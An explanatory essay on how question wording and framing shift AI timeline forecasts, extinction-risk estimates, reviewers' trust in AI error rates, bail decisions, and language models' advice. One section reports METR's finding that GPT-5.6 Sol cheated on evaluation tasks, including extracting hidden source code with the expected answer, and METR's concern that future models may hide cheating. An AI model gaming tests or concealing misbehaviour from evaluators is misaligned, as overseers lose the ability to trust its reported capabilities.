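Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047. Using only fixed probabilities, the date would have been about 2040, and using only fixed years, about 2057.

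The format also affects how reliable the more distant dates are. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Such a curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that a milestone may never be reached. It also extends beyond the years people were thinking about. The forecast of 2116 for full automation depends a good deal on the shape of the curve, because it lies 93 years after the survey and the fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead.

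### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave 1%.

The institute also asked the public about the chance of extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", and saw the odds of some other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites this result as a warning about question wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

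A percentage and a "1 in X" answer can express the same probability, so changing the format alone would change only the description. But the second version also added examples, and the comparison covers only two of the four possible combinations of format and examples.

| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | no result |
| Answer as "1 in X" | no result | 1 in 15 million |

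Either change could have lowered the estimates. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is usually 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore write 1% without meaning one chance in a hundred. Odds have no such minimum, and they may remind people of lotteries.

The examples could act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls an estimate towards it whether or not it is relevant. They could also help people express their beliefs as numbers. Someone who considers extinction less likely than death by lightning has good reason to give a very small number after learning how unlikely death by lightning is. In that case the examples supply information, so the two versions aren't information equivalent.

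Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One expected the examples to have the larger effect, while another expected the gap to persist with hardly any examples. The first reader proposed a suitable test of the two untested combinations, in which one group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events and another in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

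Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, later distinguished this problem of measuring very small probabilities from framing, which Murphy considers mainly a matter of phrasing. The distinction has some merit, since a scale that people find hard to use for small numbers could distort their answers without changing their beliefs, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the probability.

The result also doesn't show how experts would respond. Another employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because the experts there mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the odds version lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 1% to 1 in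 100,000.

Medians can make such a shift look more uniform than it is. Suppose a tenth of the people who answered in odds still said 1 in 20, and everyone else said zero. The mean would then be 0.5%, only ten times lower than if everyone had said 1 in 20. The two medians show that many members of the public have no stable number in mind for the chance of extinction. They don't show which format comes closer to what people believe, let alone to the truth.

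### What AI researchers were asked about extinction

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also give percentages. Early in 2024, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey, including from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an existential catastrophe.

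Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, told the magazine that people want to know what AI researchers think about these matters. She has since answered other criticisms in *FAQ*, where she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, and concedes that AI Impacts may have encouraged these misunderstandings by describing the 2022 survey too briefly. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they took significant steps to reduce bias and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part.

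The survey gave different people different versions of the extinction question, which helps address the objection that the questions suggest answers in a way that checks on who took part can't. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One version asked about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, as a result of future advances in AI. Another asked only about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet the median estimate was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate, as it did when people judged the probability of dying from heart disease or cancer.

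This gives Dietterich's objection some support, because drawing attention to one way AI could go wrong can make disaster seem more likely. It doesn't show that researchers would see almost no danger if the questions were neutral, since more than a third gave at least 10% even in the version with the lowest figures. In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

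The headlines also changed the event being forecast. The question also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, so the figure isn't the chance that AI will "wipe out" humanity. A question about extinction alone would be about a different event, so a lower answer to it would not be a framing effect.

Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. A small change of opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

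Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, where researchers estimated a probability instead of ranking their concerns. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance.

### Predicting events and predicting a vote

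In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on LEAP, a panel it surveys every month. Its members include computer scientists, economists and technologists. One of the first questions described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer.

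The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. But both the report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

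Bouchard compares this with an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning, and someone who is almost sure of the 55% share will be almost sure that he wins. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference with a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and separates three questions:

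- How likely is rapid progress? The answer is 23%.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? If the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, the answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? Suppose that 49 of 57 panellists would do so if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. The average number is then 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal's own figure is 35%.)

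The institute asked for the share, described it in a footnote as the probability of the panel's choice, and reported it in the main text as the probability of rapid progress. A careful person would give a different number for each of these three quantities. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which makes the average share the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the share in the likelier case, 13 of 57, whether the person gave rapid progress a 23% chance or a 1% chance.

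To recover the probability of rapid progress from the published 23%, a reader would need to know how experts expected the panel to vote if progress was rapid and if it was not. If q is that probability, and a and b are the shares expected to choose "rapid" in those two cases, then the overall expected share is qa + (1 − q)b. Setting this to 23% gives very different values of q depending on a and b.

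| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 23% | about 0% |

The institute accepted the criticism. By early December 2025 it had corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The correction can't establish which question people had in mind when they answered. The scenarios filled more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, who took part as a forecaster, admitted that he had misdescribed the question. If others made the same mistake, the average mixes predicted vote shares with ordinary probabilities.

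The institute asked about the panel because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and use them to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a question about other experts can be useful even when the person answering has fixed views. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, but would ask the direct question first. Respondents would then predict how the panel will vote and how many panellists will agree with them if progress is rapid. This would separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel.

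Bouchard originally objected to the list of scenarios because even the slow one includes a good deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. The list has no scenario in which AI barely improves. Bouchard argues that such a list may anchor people on high expectations and would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest gains.

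Murphy replied that "best matching" covers futures outside the range, so a person who expects stagnation can predict votes for "slow". That makes the list complete, but the 28% for slow progress then includes votes that panellists would cast if AI stalled. Readers therefore can't treat the figure as support for everything in the slow scenario, including the robots. Murphy's reply also doesn't rule out that people adjust their idea of normal progress to fit the list, as the students did with a fault tree that lacked some branches.

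Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted that the effect was large. He argued that panellists would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it too ambitious as a minimum. Bouchard replied that a defender of the question could explain away any result, since a high figure for "slow" could equally be taken as evidence that the wording had not misled people. Only a second version of the question, with a different list, would measure the effect.

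People also disagreed about what the descriptions meant. Bouchard saw the slow scenario as close to human-level AI, while Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached it. Respondents who gave the same percentage may have had different futures in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey in which the institute also asked the panel for timelines for the rapid scenario. A question about timing is closer to what most readers want to know, but the answers still depend on how people understand the scenario.

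### Comparing answers to the same question over time

If a question's wording shifts the answers by about the same amount each time, repeating the question can show a change of opinion even when no single answer is reliable. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were nearly identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. In 2023, even the format that gives later dates put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. AI researchers evidently came to expect faster progress, whichever way AI Impacts asked.

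It is harder to tell how much faster. For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for all occupations moved 28 years later. The group surveyed also changed in 2023, when AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two, though this seems to have made little difference. In 2024 about 10% of those invited replied, and according to Portfolio, the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

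When a decision depends on a date, it helps to check whether the answer changes with the question. Someone planning pensions might want to know whether machines will probably be able to do all human work by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for every task imply that they probably will, in either question format, while the combined forecast for every occupation implies that they probably won't. If a plan depends only on whether the chance is at least 10% by 2040, both definitions give the same answer, because the forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

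## Accuracy rates, error rates and risk scores given to human reviewers

A developer can count how often an existing AI system is wrong. The people who review the system's output, such as doctors, recruiters or judges, often see that count as a single rate. If the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, the developer can call it "80% accurate" or "20% wrong". Describing one property of a thing by its good or bad side is called *attribute framing*. People usually judge the thing more favourably when they read about the good side.

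Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, illustrate attribute framing with meat described as 75% lean or 25% fat. They follow Levin and colleagues, who in 1998 distinguished attribute framing from *risky-choice framing*, the kind found in the disease problem. The meat example involves no gamble, so a curved value function can't explain the effect by reversing people's attitude to risk. The simpler explanations are that "lean" has pleasant associations, or that people pay attention to the side they read about and neglect the other. People may also take the speaker's choice of side as a hint, as with the basketball player's made and missed shots.

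An AI system's accuracy rate and error rate give the same information only if every output is either right or wrong. A system that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines to answer 15 has an accuracy rate of 80% and an error rate of 5%, not 20%.

A reviewer's *reliance* on an AI system, or how far they follow its output, is what ultimately matters. Reliance is appropriate when the reviewer follows correct outputs and overrides wrong ones. Wording that makes reviewers more trusting could therefore improve or worsen their decisions, depending on which outputs they then accept.

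### "80% accurate", "20% wrong" or no figure

In *The effect of message framing and timing* (Kim and Song, 2020), people solved a problem with advice from an AI system. Some read a positive description of the system's performance, some read a negative one, and some read none. Those who read none accepted the advice most and found it most reasonable.

Later researchers disagree about whether the two wordings had different effects. Hunsicker and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people accept advice more from a system described as having "80% accuracy" than from one described as having a "20% error rate". But Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that Kim and Song found no difference between the two in this experiment or a later one. Kim and Song's abstract mentions only the advantage of giving no figure, so the experiment is weak evidence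 for an effect of wording.

There is evidence that people use a decision aid differently depending on whether they are told how often it is right or how often it is wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono, in which people were more likely to accept an aid's recommendations when they read that it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than when they read that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. In 2005, Lacson and colleagues also found that this wording affected how people used an automated aid when they had to spot a particular letter among others.

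The advantage of giving no figure isn't a framing effect, because "80% accurate" gives people information they wouldn't otherwise have. People tend to expect automated systems to be nearly perfect. Someone who assumed a system was right 95% of the time learns from either "80% accurate" or "20% wrong" that it makes four times as many errors as they thought, so they have good reason to follow it less.

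### Knowing the error rate without knowing the errors

Vicente and Matute tested whether a stated rate helps people resist a system's mistakes. They asked 175 Spanish-speaking students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the students had to decide which colour was more common. They classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendation beside each one, then 25 more without recommendations.

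The 60 samples came in six mixtures of dark and light cells, with ten samples of each. The system was biased, giving the wrong recommendation for all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and the right one for the other 50. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 10 in 60, or 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute had rounded to 20%.

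In the second half of the assisted phase, the students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors on the 40% samples than those who had read nothing (p = 0.022). The students who had read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from the uninformed group (p = 0.262). Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people more than emphasising accuracy does. Their direct comparison of the two wordings doesn't support this, since it found almost no sign of a difference (p = 0.997). Two wordings that work about equally well can still differ in whether their effect reaches significance against the uninformed group. The experiment is better evidence that giving a figure helps than that the choice of wording matters.

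Afterwards, the students also estimated how often the recommendations had been wrong. Some of the unassisted samples were half dark and half light, so they had no correct answer. The last column gives the share of these samples that the students classified in the direction of the system's bias.

| What the students read | Students | Average estimate of the error rate | Ambiguous samples classified in line with the bias |
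|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 64 | 27.3% | 45% |
| 80% correct | 52 | 35.0% | 46% |
| No figure | 59 | 22.3% | 54% |

All three groups overestimated the error rate. The students who had read "80% correct" overestimated it most, although that figure implies an error rate of 20%. The gap between their estimate and that of the "20% wrong" group is only about twice its standard error, so part of it may be chance. Some of the "80% correct" group may also have given the accuracy rate they remembered instead of an error rate. If nine of the 52 wrote "80" and the rest gave answers averaging 25.5%, with a spread like that of the other groups, the group's average would be about 35% and its standard deviation about 24 points. The actual standard deviation was 23.5, compared with around 14 in each of the other groups. The averages alone can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the positive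 wording led some students to confuse a success rate with an error rate.

The uninformed students gave the most accurate estimate but followed the bad recommendations most, so they evidently didn't follow them because they underestimated how often the system failed. An overall rate combines samples on which the system was always right with samples on which it was always wrong, and a reviewer cannot tell from either wording which are which.

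Being more cautious about every recommendation would not have helped. Suppose a student takes "20% wrong" as a reason to override a random fifth of the recommendations. On average, the student corrects 2 of the 10 wrong ones but changes 10 of the 50 right ones to wrong answers, making 18 errors instead of the 10 that would come from accepting every recommendation. To do better, the student has to look at each sample. Vicente and Matute's main measure counted errors only on samples where the system was wrong, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people reject correct recommendations.

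Two further experiments replaced the figures with a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. The warning again gave some protection, but in the last experiment, students with AI support still made more errors than students who worked without it. These students could do the task well on their own, so a system that was right five times out of six could do little to improve their answers, while its mistakes could mislead them.

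### Wording that changes trust but not the choice

A reviewer usually works with a system that someone else has chosen. Hunsicker and colleagues studied that choice by asking people to pick one of three systems for an organisation.

| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accurate | 25% errors | full |
| B | 85% accurate | 15% errors | partial |
| C | 95% accurate | 5% errors | none |

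The 468 participants, recruited online and mostly British, each read about one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. About half read the accuracy wording for all three systems, and the rest read the error wording for all three.

Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error wording to make people think about losses and so choose accuracy over transparency. People who compare ratios might also choose this way, because they should find the difference larger in the error wording. System A makes five times as many errors as System C, but C is only about 1.27 times as accurate as A.

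The wording had no significant effect on the choice. The odds of choosing a more accurate system under the accuracy wording were 0.81 times the odds under the error wording (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14, p = 0.226). If, for example, a third of the people who read error rates chose System C, the estimate implies that about 29% of those who read accuracy rates would choose it, with an interval from about 22% to 36%. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a moderate one in the predicted direction. The system's purpose had a larger effect, as the odds of choosing a more accurate system were nearly twice as high for the medical use as for hiring or lending.

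The wording did change how people rated the system they had chosen. On scales from 1 to 5, those who read accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, less than half the size of the effect Many Labs found in the disease problem. The wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust. Hunsicker and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember which wording they had read, so the effect may be smaller among less attentive readers.

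These two results are easy to reconcile. If "accurate" makes all three systems sound better by a similar amount, people will trust whichever they choose a little more but have no new reason to prefer one to another. The wording could have more influence when it differs between options, for instance if one supplier advertises 85% accuracy and a competitor reports 15% errors. It could also matter when people choose between using a system and using none. Hunsicker and colleagues tested neither situation, and their participants were not professional buyers.

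### Risk scores for people awaiting trial

In American courts, some officials see a score that predicts whether a person awaiting trial will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. The score can describe the chance of success (the person appears in court and is not arrested again) or the chance of failure. Either can be written as a probability, such as a 20% chance of failure, or as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 similar people failing.

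*Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* describes an experiment on these wordings with 246 people who work in pretrial courts. They read case descriptions and recommended release with or without conditions. Whether the scores described success or failure, and whether they were given as probabilities or frequencies, made no difference to the recommendations, either overall or for Black or white defendants separately. The researchers concluded that rewording the scores was not a promising way to increase their influence on recommendations.

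These participants were closer to real reviewers than students or online volunteers are, but the sample was small. If each person saw one wording, about 123 people read each version. When around half of each group recommends conditions, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 12 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of, say, 8 points.

The study did find that participants recommended conditions more often for a high score than for a low one when the defendant was white, but not when the defendant was Black. Rewording the scores can do little about this, because a reviewer who understands a score perfectly may still apply it to some people and not to others.

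### Adding a recommendation to the same score

A change in the information given to Kentucky judges had a larger effect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in the state from 2011 to 2013. Judges already received a predicted risk for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Setting no money bail is the more lenient decision because the defendant can leave jail without first posting money. Judges received no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The method of predicting risk stayed the same throughout.

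To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that lenient decisions rose from 25% to 40% in the first group and from 10% to 12% in the second. The 2-point rise presumably had another cause, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 15 − 2, or 13 points. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk threshold with those just above it. Because other things also changed at that threshold, both before and after June 2011, she subtracted the earlier gap between the two groups from the later one.

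Both methods increased lenient decisions by around 50%. Across the low- and moderate-risk cases, the increase was 10 to 15 percentage points.

Judges already had the prediction, so the recommendation should have had no effect if they used it only to judge how risky a defendant was. Albright suggests that it also changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a defendant commits a violent crime after the judge followed a recommendation, part of the blame falls on the legislature that designed it, but a judge who ignored a recommendation to be strict looks worse than if there had been none.

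A simplified version of the argument shows why the prediction doesn't need to change. Let p be the chance of misconduct, C the cost to the judge if it happens after a lenient decision, and D the cost of setting money bail. The judge is lenient if

p × C < D.

If C is 5 and D is 1, the judge is lenient whenever the risk is below 20%. If the recommendation reduces C to 4, the limit rises to 25%. A defendant with a risk of 22% now avoids money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

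The recommendation therefore adds something that rewording a score cannot. People who agree that the risk is 22% may still disagree about whether it justifies money bail. A recommendation answers that question and has an authority behind it. Judges who respond to it don't violate description invariance, because "22% risk, and the legislature advises against money bail" contains information that "22% risk" doesn't.

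Bail records show what judges decided but not why, and protection from blame is only one possible explanation. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to accept a suggestion than to work out a decision from a score. Either reason would also make judges more lenient even if predictions stayed the same.

The recommendations helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores, and so widened the gap between them. This was mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. Albright thinks these judges may have expected the recommendations to give them less political protection.

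The two court studies alone don't show that recommendations matter and wording doesn't. One used imaginary cases and the other real ones, and the wording experiment was so small that even an effect as large as the one in Kentucky might have been barely detectable. The difference in what judges are told is a better reason to expect recommendations to have more influence than wording.

### When the evaluator decides what counts as success

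A success rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that independently tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which this decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the resulting measure, the *50% time horizon*, as the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

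METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

These figures may look like three descriptions of one result, but they measure different things. Suppose a model solves a task honestly s times, cheats c times and fails f times. The success rate is

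- s / (s + c + f) if cheating counts as failure, which is how often the model solves the task by permitted means;
- s / (s + f) if the evaluator discards the cheating, which is how often it solves the task when it doesn't cheat;
- (s + c) / (s + c + f) if cheating counts as success, which is how often it gets past the scorer by any means.

A made-up example with ten attempts at each of three tasks shows how this affects the time horizon.

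| Task | Solved | Cheated | Failed | Cheating is failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | no data | 100% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% at a task length somewhere between 4 and 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 50%, so the time horizon lies beyond the longest task. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, no data remain for the 24-hour task. METR had the same problem with several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The Decoder adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours depend on extending a trend far past the length of most of the tasks.

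None of the three calculations measures how often the model could solve the task honestly if it had to, which is probably what many readers want to know. In the 12-hour example, that rate would be 30% if the model would have failed all five of the attempts in which it cheated, and 80% if it would have solved them all. Discarding those attempts gives 60%, which assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others. This estimate is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

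A reader who is more worried by "270 hours" than by "11 hours" is therefore not showing a framing effect, and neither is someone who gives different dates for different definitions of advanced AI. It would be a mistake, though, to treat either figure as the time horizon without asking how the evaluator handled cheating. When a report gives the number of honest solutions, cheating attempts and failures separately, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. They can't recover the other two rates from a single one, whereas they can always convert "20% wrong" to "80% correct" if every output is either right or wrong.

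METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It also warns that the amount of cheating may depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so even the 11.3-hour figure is a result for this model under these instructions.

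The cheating rate in a report includes only the cheating that the evaluator detected. If a model cheats in 10% of attempts and the evaluator catches 80% of those cases, the report will show 8%. If a later model cheats just as often but hides it better, so that the evaluator catches only 20%, the report will show 2%. Partly for this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

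None of the experiments above had participants read an evaluation like METR's. The closest is by Hunsicker and colleagues, whose participants chose a system from a few lines of description. Researchers could test this directly by giving some readers only the 11.3-hour figure, others only the 270-hour figure, and others all three figures with their definitions. They could then ask everyone what the model can do and whether they would allow its release. Comparing these answers with those of readers who saw the separate counts would show whether people notice that the definition of success has changed.

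## AI advice that changes with its wording or its parts

People who ask a chatbot for advice often supply the probability themselves, whereas the court officials and students in the experiments above received their figures from someone else. Someone thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup might write that it has a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, or a 40% chance of not having one. The wording of the question can change the model's advice, and the wording of the advice can then change what the person does. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

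### The same chance worded as success or failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put questions like the one about the startup to seven language models. They wrote 240 scenarios, 60 each on health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, making 2,880 questions. The gain wording gave the chance that the action would lead to a good outcome, the loss wording gave the chance that it would not, and the neutral wording gave "the estimated probability of a positive outcome". The models answered each question separately, without seeing the other wordings.

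A model had to recommend the action ("yes"), advise against it ("no") or answer "uncertain". It also rated the action's risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers to the gain and loss wordings, using two measures:

- A *category change* is any difference between the two recommendations.
- A *direct reversal* is a category change in which one recommendation is "yes" and the other is "no".

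They had complete answers for 6,644 combinations of scenario, probability and model.

| From the gain wording to the loss wording | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Same recommendation | 4,491 |
| "Uncertain" became "no" | 1,301 |
| "Yes" became "uncertain" | 681 |
| Other changes into or out of "uncertain" | 129 |
| Direct reversal | 42 |

The advice changed category in 32.4% of combinations and reversed in 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards "no". An evaluator who counted only reversals would have judged the models' advice almost perfectly stable.

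GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, changed category in 63.3% of cases. The other six models ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4% for GPT-5 and averaged about 27%.

The loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Part of the reason may be that the two wordings contain different numbers. At a 20% chance of success, the gain wording mentions 20% and the loss wording mentions 80%. The models' confidence ratings were higher with the loss wording at a 20% chance of success and slightly higher with the gain wording at 80%, so in both cases the wording with the larger number got the higher rating. The size of the number can't explain everything, because at a 60% chance of success the confidence ratings were still a little higher with the loss wording, which mentions only 40%.

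Both wordings give the same probability, but they may convey different information. A user who writes about the chance that a startup will *not* succeed may be revealing doubts, and an adviser could reasonably take those doubts into account. The question also omits how much the investor could gain and how badly they would miss the $8,000. Zhang and colleagues accept that most of their scenarios have no single correct answer. Their results show that the advice is inconsistent, but not which version is worse.

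### Separating wording from chance variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its randomness setting is zero, as it was here, so Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question three times. They used 32 of the scenarios, rewritten in a more conversational style.

Zhang and colleagues collected three answers to each of two wordings. Across all possible pairs, 7.1% of pairs with the same wording disagreed, compared with 34.3% of pairs with different wordings. These rates would be about the same if wording had no effect, so chance variation accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. When the researchers compared the first answer to one wording with the first answer to the other, the second with the second, and the third with the third, the category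 changed in 14.1% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

### How the answers read to people

Zhang and colleagues also asked three people to rate 140 pairs of answers from the main test, without telling them which model had written an answer or which wording it responded to. The figures below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the raters judged | Answer to gain wording | Answer to loss wording |
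|---|---|---|
| How risky the answer makes the action seem | 3.24 | 3.51 |
| How directly it guides the user to do or avoid something | 3.23 | 3.55 |
| How certain it sounds | 3.36 | 3.44 |

The differences in risk and directness were statistically significant, but the difference in certainty was not. Answers to the loss wording probably seemed more direct because they more often said "no" where the answer to the gain wording said "uncertain". The three raters agreed with one another only moderately, and they could have recognised the wording when an answer repeated the user's phrase.

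The raters judged how the answers read. They had no savings at stake and no decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user would invest less after reading the riskier-sounding answer. It also doesn't show how many decisions, if any, a difference of 0.27 points would change.

### Models that calculate and models that don't

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how AI models choose between risky options and found that the models fell into two groups. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were less sensitive to wording than "conversational" models and tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff.

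Reasoning doesn't seem to make a model's advice consistent on every kind of question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can both reason before answering, yet their recommendations changed category in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' main test. Reasoning probably helps more with choices between lotteries because they state the payoffs, so a model can calculate the expected value of each option. The startup question gives a probability and a stake but no possible profit, so a model can't calculate the expected value.

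More information does not reliably remove the effect either. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems modelled on the disease problem. Like people, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The models could then pick a few of seven information cards to read before deciding, on subjects such as cost, timing and side effects.

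| Model | Gap with no cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 points | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards may have narrowed the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on them counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so further reasons to play safe could change far more choices under the loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand point out this bias in the cards and add that the prompt's format changed when they introduced them. Neither problem explains why the gap grew again in two of the models when the limit rose from two cards to four. It grew from 36 to 66 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 2 to 10 points for Qwen3 235B.

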